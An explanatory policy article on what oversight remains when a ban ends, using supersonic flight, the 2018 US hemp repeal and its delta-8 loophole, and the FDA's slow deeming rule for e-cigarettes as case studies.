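# What happens to oversight when a ban on a technology is lifted

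## What a ban does and what remains when it ends

A *ban* is a legal rule that forbids an activity and offers no way to get permission for it. A *moratorium* is a ban intended to be temporary. It ends on a set date, by a later decision, or when a stated *exit condition* is met. Governments have banned alcohol, cannabis and (with a small exception) civil supersonic flight over land, and lawmakers and campaigners now propose moratoria on developing advanced AI.

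*Lifting* means any end or relaxation of a ban. The activity is lawful from that day, but it is still subject to *residual law*, meaning general law such as product liability, fraud law or food law. A *replacement regime* is the set of licences, standards or duties written for the activity itself, and it may start on the same day, years later, or never. Its important element is a *binding control*, a legal duty that applies to everyone who carries out the activity and is backed by a penalty. A *regulatory gap*, also called a regulatory vacuum, is the time after lifting when no binding control specific to the activity is in force.

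### Why a ban can hide a missing regulator

Enforcing a ban takes few rules or institutions, because a prosecutor only has to show that someone did the forbidden thing. Nobody has to decide how much of it is safe, what equipment is good enough or who is competent to do it.

Issuing permits takes an agency more preparation than enforcing a ban. Biber and Ruhl (2016), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, place permits between exemption, where nobody needs permission, and prohibition, where nobody can get it. General permits are close to exemption, since the agency allows a whole class of activity unless it withdraws its approval. Specific permits are close to prohibition, since the activity stays forbidden until the agency approves a particular applicant. Before an agency issues a general permit, it usually has to establish whether the activity is likely to do significant harm. With specific permits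 it can judge harm case by case, but it has to build a large system for handling applications. A ban requires neither the assessment nor the system, so when a legislature simply repeals one, the activity goes from prohibited to exempt because nobody has built any of the controls in between.

Permits also give regulators information. Biber and Ruhl point out that an agency can combine what applicants tell it to learn how widespread an activity's effects are and where they fall. A ban leads to arrests and seizures, but the people who break it have good reason to keep no records. The BMJ's *Why doctors should support regulated markets in illicit drugs* (2018), an opinion piece, describes street drugs under prohibition as having unknown potency and purity, no quality control, and no guidance about content or risk. The piece uses this as an argument against prohibition, but a government would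 also inherit these conditions when a legal market opened. The Global Commission on Drug Policy's *Regulation* (2018), which also favours legal markets, treats the capacity of state institutions to run one as a real difficulty of the transition.

A ban can also keep an existing regulator from getting involved. More than half of US states have legalised cannabis for medical or adult use while the federal ban stayed in place. According to the National Academies' *Cannabis Policy Impacts Public Health and Health Equity* (2024), the federal government has given those states only limited guidance because cannabis is still illegal under federal law. The new commercial markets needed policies on everything from cultivation and processing to marketing and sales.

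The US ban on civil supersonic flight took the place of a noise standard that nobody knew how to write. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, prohibited civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1, the speed of sound, in the United States because it was worried about sonic booms. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) recounts that the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was poor at the time, and that researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom, which a speed limit did not require. In 1978 the agency declined to set takeoff and landing noise limits for future supersonic aircraft, again because it lacked technical information. It asked for information in 1986, proposed limits in 1990, withdrew them in 1994, proposed limits again in 2020, and then turned to negotiating an international standard. The 2026 document proposes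 to repeal the 1973 prohibition but leaves takeoff and landing noise to a later rule. Evidence on public tolerance is also still to come. NASA's quiet research aircraft, the X-59, first broke the sound barrier on June 5, 2026, and the FAA expects later surveys of people under its flight path to help set noise thresholds.

The supersonic rule let the FAA authorise individual test flights, so it was never a complete ban. On February 10, 2025, the company Boom Supersonic used one such authorisation to show that an aircraft could pass Mach 1 without a boom reaching the ground. The FAA now cites that flight, which a ban without exceptions would have blocked, as a reason for repeal.

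The FAA proposes replacing the ban with an interim control that would start the day the ban ended. An operator could exceed Mach 1 only after satisfying the agency that the pressure of any boom at the surface would stay at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot. Laws that remain in force also cover some of the unfinished work, because the FAA may not certify a new aircraft type before setting noise rules for it.

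### Who chooses the date

A ban can end by statute, expiry, court ruling or executive decision, and different people control the timing in each case.

A legislature that repeals a ban can delay the repeal until rules exist, or let the activity start at once and leave the rules for later. The 2018 Farm Bill removed hemp, a form of the cannabis plant, from the Controlled Substances Act, the main US drug statute. The National Academies say that this created a lucrative industry in intoxicating cannabis products that are legally hemp.

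If a ban has an expiry date, the legislature that passed it decided when it would end, knowing less about how the technology would develop than legislators know now. The current legislature can change the date only by passing a law, so a deadlock lets the ban end without a vote. The regulator does at least get years of notice.

When a court strikes down a ban, the timing depends on the litigants and judges, none of whom is responsible for writing the rules that follow. The court may delay the effect of its judgment to give lawmakers time, but it doesn't have to, and it cannot create a licensing office.

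Lifting a ban by executive decision seems easiest to coordinate because the agency that withdraws the ban can often write the replacement in the same document, though the process can take longer than the executive wants. In June 2025 a presidential order told the FAA to repeal the supersonic prohibition by December 3, 2025. The FAA published a proposal rather than a repeal on July 2, 2026, as National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) reports, and took comments until August 17. It aims to finish both this rule and the one on takeoff and landing noise by mid-2027, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026). In March 2026 the House passed a bill on the same prohibition, which was waiting in the Senate when the FAA signed its proposal. Under the bill, the FAA would still write the standard,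 but Congress would set the deadlines in law.

### Funding bans and voluntary pauses

Some so-called bans only withhold government funding, and the research stays lawful for anyone who can pay for it another way. Such a ban may work almost like a legal prohibition if the state funds nearly all the research in a field, but it may only move the work out of public laboratories if companies fund it. Ending a funding ban can increase oversight, since public grants usually come with conditions and private money may not. Any regulatory gap in privately funded research existed throughout the ban.

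A voluntary pause is even weaker. Companies or researchers agree to stop, but nobody can prosecute a participant who resumes, and the pause ends whenever a participant decides to end it. The activity never became unlawful, so there is no ban to lift, and the lack of binding control predates the pause. That lack is easy to miss during the pause because the activity stops, as it would under a ban.

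### Four questions and a count of months

Whether control continues after a ban is lifted depends on who has authority over the activity, who the duties apply to, what the penalty is for breaking them, and whether the regulator can act on the first day.

Authority means legal power that a body already holds. The FAA has a statutory duty to control aircraft noise and sonic booms, so it can replace the supersonic prohibition without waiting for Congress; an agency without such power can only ask for it. The hemp repeal had problems with coverage, and the National Academies' 2024 report called for the federal government to close regulatory loopholes on intoxicating hemp products (Lowry, 2024, *To Protect Public Health, Federal Government Should Provide Guidance to States*). Penalties distinguish duties from advice. Readiness, the most practical of the four, covers staff, test methods, application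 forms and finished rules.

Sources disagree about how long US agencies take to finish rules. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined 16 rules in 2009 and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, from Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants stronger regulation, gives an average of 2.4 years for economically significant rules and 3.8 years for those of 2016. *What Regulatory Ossification*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, gives a median of only 13 months and attributes the long delays to particular agencies. The workplace safety regulator, for example, issued just four rules in the period studied, and they took an average of a decade from proposal to completion.

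Part of the disagreement comes from how rulemaking times were measured. An average from sixteen case studies is not very reliable, a median doesn't show how long the slow cases took, and Cato's median includes some "instantaneous rulemakings". Agencies can also move faster by issuing a rule without first publishing a proposal, which GAO later found they had done for about 35 percent of major rules from 2003 to 2010. Someone planning to lift a ban might reasonably allow one to four years for an ordinary rule, and more if the regulator doesn't yet know what level is safe.

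The length of a gap is the number of months from the lifting of a ban until the first binding control takes effect. Proposals do not end the gap, and neither do laws that have passed but not yet taken effect. For example, if a country lifted a long-standing ban on selling home gene-editing kits, the gap would last until a binding control on the kits was in force.

| Date | Event | Months since lifting | Does the gap close? |
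|---|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2021 | Repeal of the ban takes effect | 0 | The gap opens |
| September 1, 2021 | The health ministry publishes voluntary safety guidance | 6 | No: there is no penalty |
| June 1, 2022 | A licensing duty starts for sellers with more than 50 staff | 15 | No: small sellers are exempt |
| February 1, 2023 | Parliament passes a law that makes every seller hold a licence or pay a fine | 23 | No: the law is not yet in force |
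| September 1, 2023 | The licensing law comes into force | 30 | Yes |
| January 1, 2024 | The licensing office's first inspectors start work | 34 | It has already closed |

The gap lasted 30 months. When the ban was lifted, the country's consumer safety office could use general product law to recall a kit that had injured someone, but no body had the power to set conditions for sale. Sellers had no duties specific to the kits. They could be punished only for fraud or for selling dangerous goods, and no official had the job of checking. By September 2023, authority, coverage and penalty were all adequate, but readiness took another four months, a delay that the length of the gap alone does not show.

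The count is also strict, and may overstate the exposure. If large sellers account for nearly all the kits, most of the market was under licence from month 15, even though the count treats the next 15 months as a gap. With the strict count, two people working from the same dates will get the same number, but that number needs a note about partial coverage.

### Two expectations about what follows

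A common expectation is that repeal usually leaves little binding control, and that new rules come late if at all. Wansley (2016) gives a general argument for this in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*. He argues that US agencies predictably fail to regulate new technologies while regulation is still politically possible, because they must first gather evidence that does not yet exist, and the industry gains political strength while they wait. He was writing about technologies that had spread without any general ban, chiefly fracking, e-cigarettes and self-driving cars, so applying his argument to a repeal requires some extrapolation. He also concedes that he cannot prove it in the abstract and relies on cases. He proposes a temporary moratorium during which the agency runs experiments. The agency must then either move to rulemaking or end the moratorium, so if the experiments settled nothing,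 it could end the moratorium with no rule in place.

The opposite view is that residual law and later rules are usually enough. Wansley describes and criticises two versions of it. In the "Common Law" model, the state lets the market innovate until someone shows that a rule is worth its costs. In the "Laboratory of Democracy" model, states and local governments try different rules and the best one prevails. The history of alcohol regulation offers some support for this view. The Center for Alcohol Policy's *Cooperative Federalism and Substance Regulation* (2015) notes that states continued to control alcohol in various ways after the Twenty-First Amendment ended national Prohibition. But alcohol is a favourable case, because it was familiar and states had regulated it before Prohibition.

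Thierer (2022) offers a different reassurance, arguing that informal, collaborative arrangements, or "soft law", are filling the governance gap. Soft law may well change how firms behave, but it is not binding control. Thierer also starts from the premise that Congress has failed to keep up and the agencies are overwhelmed, which is close to what the pessimists believe.

The two camps can agree on every date in a case and still disagree about it. A 30-month gap weakens the optimists' case only if residual law failed to deal with the harms that arose in those months, and even a two-month gap does little to support it if there were no inspectors to enforce the first binding control. The four questions therefore have to be asked about the residual law as well as the replacement regime.

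Several of the best-documented repeals concern products that few people would call technologies, such as alcohol, cannabis and hemp. But *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) defines technologies as applications of knowledge that convert inputs into outputs, solve problems or generate new opportunities, which covers a distillery or a hemp extraction plant. Wansley also counts consumer products among the sources of emerging risk, along with industrial processes and the byproducts of research. The legal sequence is the same either way. The prohibition ends, and a duty with a penalty either replaces it or does not. However, regulators know more at the start in some cases than in others. Governments knew how whiskey affects people long before they made it legal again, while the FAA, after 53 years, is still collecting data on how much sonic boom people will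 tolerate.

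## Checking which laws still apply after repeal

Before legislators repeal a ban, they can list the laws that will still apply afterwards and the bodies that will enforce them. Congress did part of this work well when it lifted the US ban on hemp. It set up licensing for farmers and kept food law in force. But it also legalised intoxicating sweets, apparently by accident, and eight years later a new law is about to ban most of them again.

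### How to make the list

The list should start from activities rather than agencies, because each agency knows what it covers but none is responsible for finding activities that no agency covers. A ban on a plant prohibits growing it, extracting its chemicals, converting those chemicals into others, adding them to food and selling the food to children. Each activity needs its own row showing the law that will still apply, the body that can enforce it, and anything that body would lack on the first day after repeal.

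If a row lists no law, legislators have found a regulatory gap before it opens. There may also be a gap where a row lists a general law, because the law may not grant suitable powers or the agency may lack the staff to use them. A repeal may also include a savings clause, which leaves named laws unaffected. The clause preserves an agency's existing powers and all their limits, but adds no new powers.

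Someone who knows how the products are made should also work out the strongest one that fits the definition of what becomes lawful. In the hemp case, this takes one multiplication. Legislators can then decide whether they want to allow that product.

### The list for hemp in 2018

From 1970, the Controlled Substances Act treated most cannabis as marijuana, and nobody could lawfully grow or handle it without a registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The 2018 Farm Bill removed hemp from that act on December 20, 2018. It defined hemp as the plant *Cannabis sativa*, including all its derivatives, extracts, cannabinoids and isomers, with no more than 0.3 percent delta-9 THC by dry weight. Cannabinoids are the characteristic compounds of cannabis, and delta-9 THC is the one mainly responsible for the high. Isomers are molecules with the same atoms in a different arrangement.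 Hemp can contain a lot of cannabidiol (CBD), a cannabinoid that does not intoxicate.

A careful list from that month might have looked like the one below. USDA is the US Department of Agriculture, and FDA is the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates food, drugs and cosmetics.

| Activity | Federal law still in force | Who could act | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing hemp | Licensing provisions of the Farm Bill | USDA, states and tribes | Finished plans, though older pilot programmes covered the wait |
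| Putting CBD or THC in food or supplements | Food law | FDA | Age limits, content limits and perhaps staff |
| Selling vapes and smokable hemp | Drug or tobacco law, for some products | FDA, for the same products | Authority over the rest |
| Converting CBD into intoxicating compounds | Drug law, unless the hemp exception applied | DEA | A definition that settled the matter |
| Selling to children | Nothing specific to hemp | States, if they passed a law | A federal minimum age |

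Congress settled most questions about growing hemp. Under the U.S. Code (2018), a state or tribe that wanted to regulate its own growers had to send USDA a plan for land records, THC tests, disposal of plants over the limit and annual inspections of at least a random sample of growers. It also had to certify that it had the resources and personnel to carry out the plan. Where no state or tribal plan applied, growers needed a USDA licence. A grower who broke the rules through negligence had to follow a corrective plan, and one who did so three times in five years was barred from growing hemp for five years. Officials had to report anything worse than negligence to the Attorney General.

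Hemp growing also stayed regulated while USDA wrote its new rules. Hogan Lovells' *President Signs 2018 Farm Bill with Hemp Reforms* (2018) explains that, until the new programmes existed, people could grow hemp only under pilot programmes authorised by a 2014 law. USDA published an interim rule on October 31, 2019, according to slides from North Carolina A&T State University. The pilot programmes' conditions covered the ten months between the 2018 Farm Bill and the interim rule.

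The federal THC limit applied to hemp that inspectors tested in the field within 30 days of harvest, according to Cannabis Business Times' *Federal Court Rules Virginia’s Total THC Hemp Regulations Supersede 2018 Farm Bill*. There was no matching test for finished products such as gummies, drinks and oils. For those, Congress relied on a savings clause that left food and drug law, and the FDA's powers under it, unchanged.

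That law was strict as written. It bars the active ingredients of approved drugs from food and dietary supplements unless the FDA issues a rule allowing them, and CBD is the active ingredient of Epidiolex, an approved epilepsy drug. *A New Way Forward for Cannabidiol (CBD) and Other Hemp Products* (Cournoyer, Woodcock and Birenbaum, 2023), a presentation by FDA officials, lists "CBD is legal" among common misconceptions. It also estimates the CBD market at more than $5 billion.

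In January 2023 the FDA said its existing frameworks for food and supplements were not appropriate for CBD and that it would ask Congress for a new one. There must be reasonable certainty that a food ingredient does no harm, and the FDA may not weigh benefits against risks as it does for drugs. Janet Woodcock, then principal deputy commissioner, wrote in *FDA Concludes that Existing Regulatory Frameworks for Foods and Supplements are Not Appropriate for Cannabidiol* that the agency lacked adequate evidence on how much CBD people could take, and for how long, before it harmed them. The FDA therefore would not write a rule to allow CBD in food, and it refused three petitions asking for a rule on supplements. The controls it thought useful, such as content limits and a minimum purchase age, would need a new law.

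The supplement industry was angry, and the Council for Responsible Nutrition's *FDA Response on CBD Fails Consumers and Industry* (2023) criticized the FDA for "four years of inaction". The FDA answered that it had never promised a rule, and had said only that it would consider one if CBD could meet the safety standard. That seems a fair reading of the statute, but it doesn't help much with oversight. The law made many of these products illegal, but the FDA enforced it mostly through warning letters and had no power to set milder conditions that sellers might have followed.

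Oversight was weaker for smokable flower and vapes. The FDA officials noted that inhalable hemp products would have no FDA oversight unless they met the definition of a product type the agency already regulated. A table row for them in 2018 would have shown this without further research.

### A limit for a field, applied to a gummy

A percentage is a sensible way to classify a crop, because an inspector wants to know what kind of plant is growing in the field. The effect on a consumer depends on the amount of THC, and the definition put no limit on that. A gummy that weighs 4 grams, or 4,000 milligrams, could contain

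0.003 × 4,000 mg = 12 mg

of delta-9 THC and still be hemp. (The figure is slightly lower if the water in the gummy doesn't count towards dry weight.) Virginia later set its limit for retail hemp products at 2 mg per package, a sixth of that amount. The sugar and gelatine make the gummy legal, since adding more of them lowers the percentage without removing any THC. A 50-gram chocolate bar could hold 150 mg on the same reasoning.

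In November 2025 Congress replaced this limit, for final products, with 0.4 mg of total THC and similar compounds per container. For a gummy packaged alone, the new limit is a thirtieth of the old one. For a jar of twenty gummies, which could have held 240 mg under the old definition, it is a six-hundredth, because the new limit applies to the whole jar. The statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§1639o Definitions* (2026), defines "container" as the innermost packaging around the product, so sellers cannot get a higher limit by putting several gummies in one packet.

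The new number addresses intoxication, but it also catches some "full-spectrum" CBD products, which are extracts that keep traces of the plant's other compounds. President Trump acknowledged this in a December 2025 executive order and told officials to work with Congress on a definition that would keep suitable CBD products available. The sponsor of the change, Senator Mitch McConnell, had meant to preserve non-intoxicating CBD, according to FDA Law Blog's *Changes to “Hemp” Definition Set to Close the Farm Bill Loophole* (2026). Two definitions in seven years have erred in opposite directions, and testing each number on products already for sale or easy to make could have revealed the error.

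### Delta-8 and the courts

The Farm Bill's definition of hemp covered derivatives, cannabinoids and isomers, but its 0.3 percent limit applied only to delta-9 THC. The limit did not restrict delta-8 THC, an isomer of delta-9 that is also intoxicating. Cannabis plants produce only a little delta-8, but a processor could make it by chemically converting CBD from lawful, CBD-rich hemp, and a manufacturer could then put it into sweets or vapes.

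The DEA argued that THC acetate ester (THCO) was still a controlled substance because it does not occur naturally in the cannabis plant. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Federal Definition of Hemp* (2025) reports that one federal appeals court rejected this reading of the law and another had already accepted delta-8 THC as hemp.

In the delta-8 case, AK Futures, which made delta-8 vaping products, wanted to stop a distributor from infringing its trademark. The court had to decide whether the products were lawful and so could have a trademark. In May 2022 the Ninth Circuit found that they were lawful under the plain text of the statute. If Congress had created a loophole by accident, the judges wrote, "then it is for Congress to fix its mistake" (quoted in the ABA Journal). Miller Nash's *The Ninth Circuit Leaves Open the Delta-8 THC Legal Loophole* cautions that a ruling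 on a preliminary injunction about trademarks gives nobody an unlimited licence to sell delta-8. Still, a legislature would be unwise to rely on a court to correct a badly drafted definition.

### What the states could do

The end of the federal hemp ban left states free to keep or pass their own, though businesses argued otherwise for years. Arkansas enacted its USDA-approved plan for growers in 2019, according to the Eighth Circuit's opinion on the state's later product ban. The governor signed that ban, Act 629, in April 2023, prohibiting delta-8, delta-10 and other intoxicating hemp products. A federal judge blocked it on September 7, 2023, according to Cannabusiness Law's *8th Circuit Reverses Key Hemp Industry Victory in Arkansas*.

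The Eighth Circuit reversed that decision on June 24, 2025, reasoning that the Farm Bill allowed states to legalise hemp but did not require them to (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025). By then, Arkansas had been unable to enforce its ban for more than 21 months. In *Attorney General Griffin Successfully Defends Arkansas’s Ban on Dangerous Psychoactive Hemp Products*, the state's attorney general said that anyone, including children, could buy the drugs during that period.

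Virginia did better with a 2023 law that counted total THC and limited the amount in each package. The Fourth Circuit upheld the total-THC standard in January 2025, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Federal Appeals Court Deals Another Blow to Intoxicating Hemp Products in Virginia* (2025). Naeem's *Federal Circuit Court Confirms States’ Authority to Regulate Hemp-Derived Cannabinoids* (2025) reports that the Seventh Circuit also sided with state regulators, and a challenge to California's ban on detectable THC in hemp foods failed too.

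A clearer repeal would probably have avoided some of this litigation. The clause that preserves stricter state laws mentions hemp production but not retail sale. Another provision stops states from blocking hemp shipments that pass through them. States could still ban shops from selling these products, but each had to pass its own law to do so. Illinois's new restrictions took effect only in November 2026. Some businesses sued just before then, and Seyfarth Shaw's *The Week In Weed* (2026) reports that the state agreed not to enforce the restrictions against them for now.

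### How much harm, and how large a market

The FDA has received reports of adverse events involving delta-8 products and has warned that manufacturers may use harmful chemicals to make them. It has also warned about people accidentally eating foods that contain THC. For CBD, the agency cites studies that point to possible liver damage, interactions with medicines and harm to the male reproductive system.

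This evidence shows that hazards exist better than it shows how common the harm is. The FDA officials' 2023 presentation gave no count of delta-8 reports, and its breakdown of people's reasons for using CBD came from only 16 cases. An adverse event report can't show by itself that a product caused an illness, and nobody can calculate a rate from such reports without knowing the number of users. The reports are enough to justify child-resistant packaging or an age limit, which impose little burden if the danger turns out to be small. They are much weaker support for choosing between a ban and a licensed market, because they don't compare hemp products with the products people would buy instead.

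Market figures come mostly from people with an interest in them. The FDA's estimate of more than $5 billion covers CBD alone. Senators Tim Sheehy and Amy Klobuchar, who want to regulate hemp products instead of banning them, cite a $30 billion industry with about 350,000 jobs, as Cat Country 102.9's *Montana Senator Tim Sheehy And Amy Klobuchar Team Up On Hemp Regulation* reports. Other accounts use figures from Whitney Economics, a cannabis and hemp research firm, but STL.News' *Federal Hemp THC Restrictions Threaten Billions* (2026) warns that the firm's often-quoted $28.3 billion is not an estimate of the whole industry's value. These sums cover different products and years, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth. It seems safe to say that the market is worth billions of dollars and that most of it appeared after the repeal.

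### The return of prohibition

Section 781 of Public Law 119-37, a government spending package, became law on November 12, 2025. Besides the limit per container, it counts total THC towards the 0.3 percent threshold, including THCA, an acid in the raw plant that turns into delta-9 THC when heated. It excludes cannabinoids that the plant cannot produce, and natural ones such as delta-8 if they are made outside the plant. A product outside the new definition of hemp becomes marijuana or controlled THC again.

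Congress gave the industry a year's notice. It also gave the FDA 90 days to publish lists of the cannabinoids the plant produces and of those with effects like THC, and to explain the term "container" further. That deadline was February 10, 2026. The FDA had still not published the lists by September 28, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Statutory Definition of Hemp and Implications for Agricultural Policy* (2026).

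In September 2026 Congress used a short-term funding bill to delay most of the ban from November 12 to December 11. The Senate voted 61 to 32 against considering an amendment that would have removed the delay, and the House passed the bill by 370 to 48, as Townhall's *Congress Votes to Hit Pause on Federal Hemp Ban* (2026) reports. The delay did not cover cannabinoids that the plant cannot produce. Mondaq's *A Temporary Reprieve For Hemp-THC Products… But What Now?* (2026) describes this as a carve-out for fully synthetic compounds, and Angell (2026), in *First Phase Of Renewed Federal Hemp Product Ban Takes Effect*, reported on November 12 that the ban on them was in force. Delta-8 occurs naturally in small amounts, so the ban on it appears to have been delayed until December.

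Sheehy and Klobuchar introduced the Hemp Guardrails Act on November 17, 2026. In its original form, the bill would remove the 0.4 mg limit and keep delta-9 products legal, but exclude delta-8, delta-10 and some other intoxicating compounds. It would ban sales to people under 21 and make it illegal for them to possess the products. The FDA would have to set standards for testing, packaging, recalls and factory registration.

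National Law Review's *Hemp Guardrails Act* (2026) notes that the original bill would take effect on December 11 but give the FDA 180 days from enactment to write those standards. If the president signed it on December 11, the standards would be due on June 9, 2027. The bill also raised the THC threshold to 1 percent and set no limit in milligrams. If that percentage applied to finished gummies, as the 2018 threshold did, a 4-gram gummy could contain 40 mg of THC, more than three times what the 2018 threshold allowed. *Bipartisan Senators Revise Hemp Bill With New Regulations* (Angell, 2026) reported on December 4 that the sponsors had significantly rewritten the bill, so these provisions may have changed. The ban was still due to take effect the following week.

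### Ban or regulate

Supporters of the ban mostly talk about children and what Congress meant in 2018. Senator Ted Budd said that children should not be "the testing ground" for an industry exploiting a loophole. Townhall replies that state laws already prohibit sales to minors, but that is hard to reconcile with the Arkansas attorney general's description of his state while the injunction was in force. Senator James Lankford wrote to colleagues that another delay would amount to "nationwide legalization of marijuana" (Angell, 2026, *Allowing Hemp THC Sales To Continue Would Effectively Legalize Marijuana Nationwide*). Attorneys general in several states also opposed delay because states had already aligned their laws with the new definition. Bloomberg Law's *How Congress Created a Legal Market for THC* describes an earlier request from 28 attorneys general for Congress to close the loophole.

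Producers answer that they had asked for rules and that a ban punishes companies for the lack of them. ONE HEMP (2026), a coalition of CBD companies and researchers, wants FDA oversight and national standards. Crescent Canna, a drinks and edibles company, told Townhall that it had laid off half its employees during the wait. Its chief executive also complained that survival had taken "an army of lobbyists and tens of millions of dollars", which suggests that the law became much harder to change once the industry existed. Other critics dislike both options. Drug Policy Watch's *The Hemp Guardrails Act* supports keeping hemp products from children but objects that the Senate bill would make lawbreakers of the young people it is supposed to protect.

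Both camps accept that the 2018 arrangement failed, and both rely on agencies that are unlikely to deliver what the camps promise. The Congressional Research Service's *Change to Federal Definition of Hemp and Implications for Federal Enforcement* (2025) warns that the FDA and DEA may lack the resources to enforce a ban. The Senate bill depends on the FDA finishing a full set of product standards in six months, but the agency has already missed a deadline for publishing some lists. Regulation seems the better long-term choice if the aim is to control what people consume, since it at least creates tests, records and recalls. But the November bill would repeat part of the original mistake unless its sponsors have added a limit per serving and delayed legal sales until the standards are finished.

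### The four questions in 2018 and now

One thing to check is who has authority. In 2018, USDA and the states had clear authority over growers. The FDA had authority over foods, supplements and drugs, but not over some inhalable products. As of December 4, 2026, the DEA has regained authority over products with cannabinoids that the plant cannot produce. It will regain authority over most other intoxicating hemp products on December 11 unless Congress acts.

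*Who do the duties cover?* Every hemp grower needed a licence or other authorisation under the 2018 law. Food makers had to obey food law, but no federal duty was written specifically for makers and sellers of intoxicating hemp. The first phase of the new ban now covers anyone who deals in the fully synthetic compounds. The December phase would cover nearly every seller of intoxicating hemp and some sellers of CBD.

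*What is the penalty?* A careless hemp grower could lose the right to grow, while the maker of an illegal gummy could usually expect a warning letter. Sellers whose products lose their hemp status now face fines and imprisonment under drug law. Those penalties may be rare. The Justice Department has not generally prioritised prosecuting marijuana activity that complies with state law, and since the 2015 budget Congress has barred it from spending money to stop states from running medical marijuana programmes.

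*Can the regulator act on the first day?* Regulators could oversee growers immediately because the pilot programmes were already running. The FDA took four years to conclude that its frameworks for food and supplements did not suit CBD. In late 2026 the DEA can immediately use existing criminal law, but it may not have enough staff. The FDA has not published its lists, so sellers and police have to work out for themselves which rarer compounds count.

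By the strict count, there was no regulatory gap for growing hemp. For most intoxicating hemp products, the federal gap will have lasted just under 96 months if the ban takes effect on December 11.

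## Bans ended by a court or by an expiry date

When a ban ends by court ruling or on an expiry date, the people responsible for the replacement rules don't choose the day, and the rules may not be ready. With hemp, Congress did choose the day, even if it misjudged what it was legalising.

An agency defending a ban in court has a reason not to prepare for losing. If it drafts milder rules, the other side can cite the draft as proof that the ban was never necessary. This may have happened with e-cigarettes in the US, though that is an inference from the dates.

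### How the FDA lost its first hold on e-cigarettes

An e-cigarette uses a battery to heat a liquid containing nicotine, and the user inhales vapour instead of smoke. Sottera, a company trading as NJOY, had imported e-cigarettes since 2007. In April 2009 the FDA refused entry to one of its shipments, partly because the products appeared to be unapproved drug-device combinations. This was not strictly a ban, because a manufacturer could apply for approval, and the FDA said in court that one might well get it. But NJOY sold its products for "smoking pleasure" and not as a treatment, so approval as a drug was of little use to it.

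Another importer sued that month, and NJOY joined the case. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia granted them an injunction in *Smoking Everywhere, Inc. v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2010), and the D.C. Circuit upheld it on appeal on December 7, 2010, in *Sottera, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2010).

The appeal depended on a Supreme Court decision from 2000 about ordinary cigarettes, which the FDA had tried to regulate as devices for delivering nicotine. The Supreme Court reasoned that the FDA may approve a drug only if it is safe. The agency had found tobacco unsafe, so it would have to ban cigarettes if it classed them as drugs. But Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965 on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale. The FDA therefore had no power over tobacco under drug law unless the seller claimed a health benefit. In *Sottera* the FDA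 argued that this decision covered only the products in those six laws. Two of the three judges thought it covered every tobacco product sold without health claims.

The third judge, Merrick Garland, reached the same result for a different reason. He wrote that the Supreme Court's reasoning did not apply to e-cigarettes, because they contain no tobacco and the FDA had already approved nicotine gum and patches. But the Tobacco Control Act, which Congress passed in June 2009, covers any product "made or derived from tobacco", and the nicotine in NJOY's liquid came from tobacco plants. The FDA thus had nearly 18 months' notice, before the appeal ruling, that e-cigarettes might fall under the Act.

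### A power that needed a rule first

On paper, the FDA still had considerable authority over e-cigarettes after the ruling. It could treat an e-cigarette as a drug if the seller made therapeutic claims, and regulate the rest under the Tobacco Control Act, which allows it to restrict sales and advertising, control manufacturing and set product standards. The D.C. Circuit counted this "unquestioned" authority as a reason to let the imports in, since the agency could use it to reduce any harm to the public.

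On the day of the ruling, however, the FDA could not yet apply the Act to e-cigarettes. The Act immediately covered only cigarettes, cigarette tobacco, roll-your-own tobacco and smokeless tobacco. To cover any other product, the agency first had to issue a regulation "deeming" it subject to the Act, CSP Daily News reported, citing an FDA letter of April 2011. In that letter, the agency said it would not appeal. It also accepted that e-cigarettes did not yet need its review before going on sale and said it was still developing a strategy, according to Gromov (2011), in *Letter to Stakeholders*.

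The judges had treated the FDA's authority to regulate e-cigarettes as if it meant the agency was ready to regulate them. Until the deeming rule took effect, no federal tobacco rule set a minimum age for buying an e-cigarette, made the manufacturer register or required a list of ingredients. In *FDA Acts to Protect Public Health by Extending Authority over Tobacco Products* (Myers, 2011), the president of the advocacy group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids complained that the ruling had opened a loophole for adding nicotine to many kinds of product, but he welcomed the FDA's plan to write a rule. Many states banned sales to minors in the meantime.

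### Why the rule took 68 months

The deeming rule took effect on August 8, 2016, 68 months after the *Sottera* ruling and about 63 months after the FDA decided not to appeal. Most of the delay came before the agency proposed the rule. In July 2011 it told interested parties to expect one, according to the law firm Troutman, but it did not propose it until April 2014, 40 months after the ruling. The agency took another two years to finish the rule, which took effect 90 days later.

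Scientific uncertainty is part of the explanation. Wansley argues that it delays US agencies because the law makes them justify a rule with evidence they may not yet have. When the FDA proposed its e-cigarette rule, its commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, wrote that novel products raised "many unanswered questions" about health, according to Psychiatric News' *FDA Proposes Rule to Regulate E-Cigarettes*.

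The FDA also chose to write one rule for all tobacco products the Act did not yet cover. *Deeming Tobacco Products To Be Subject to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2016) covers e-cigarettes, cigars, pipe tobacco, waterpipes, gels and products not yet invented. The agency had to decide whether to include all cigars or only some, and which equipment counted as part of a product, like an e-cigarette battery, and which as an accessory, like an ashtray. A rule that only set a minimum age for e-cigarettes would have avoided most of these questions. But the Act lets the FDA restrict sales only of products it has already deemed subject to it, so even that rule would have had to bring e-cigarettes under the whole Act, including its requirement that new products get permission before sale.

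That requirement was the hardest to meet. A new tobacco product can reach the market more easily if it is substantially equivalent to one that was on sale on February 15, 2007, but few e-cigarettes had such a predecessor. Enforcing the requirement from the first day would have taken existing e-cigarettes off the shelves, so the FDA let manufacturers keep selling them while they applied. Commenters had warned that unreviewed products might then stay on the market indefinitely. The agency later postponed the deadline for e-cigarette applications to 2022, and a federal court brought it forward to 2020.

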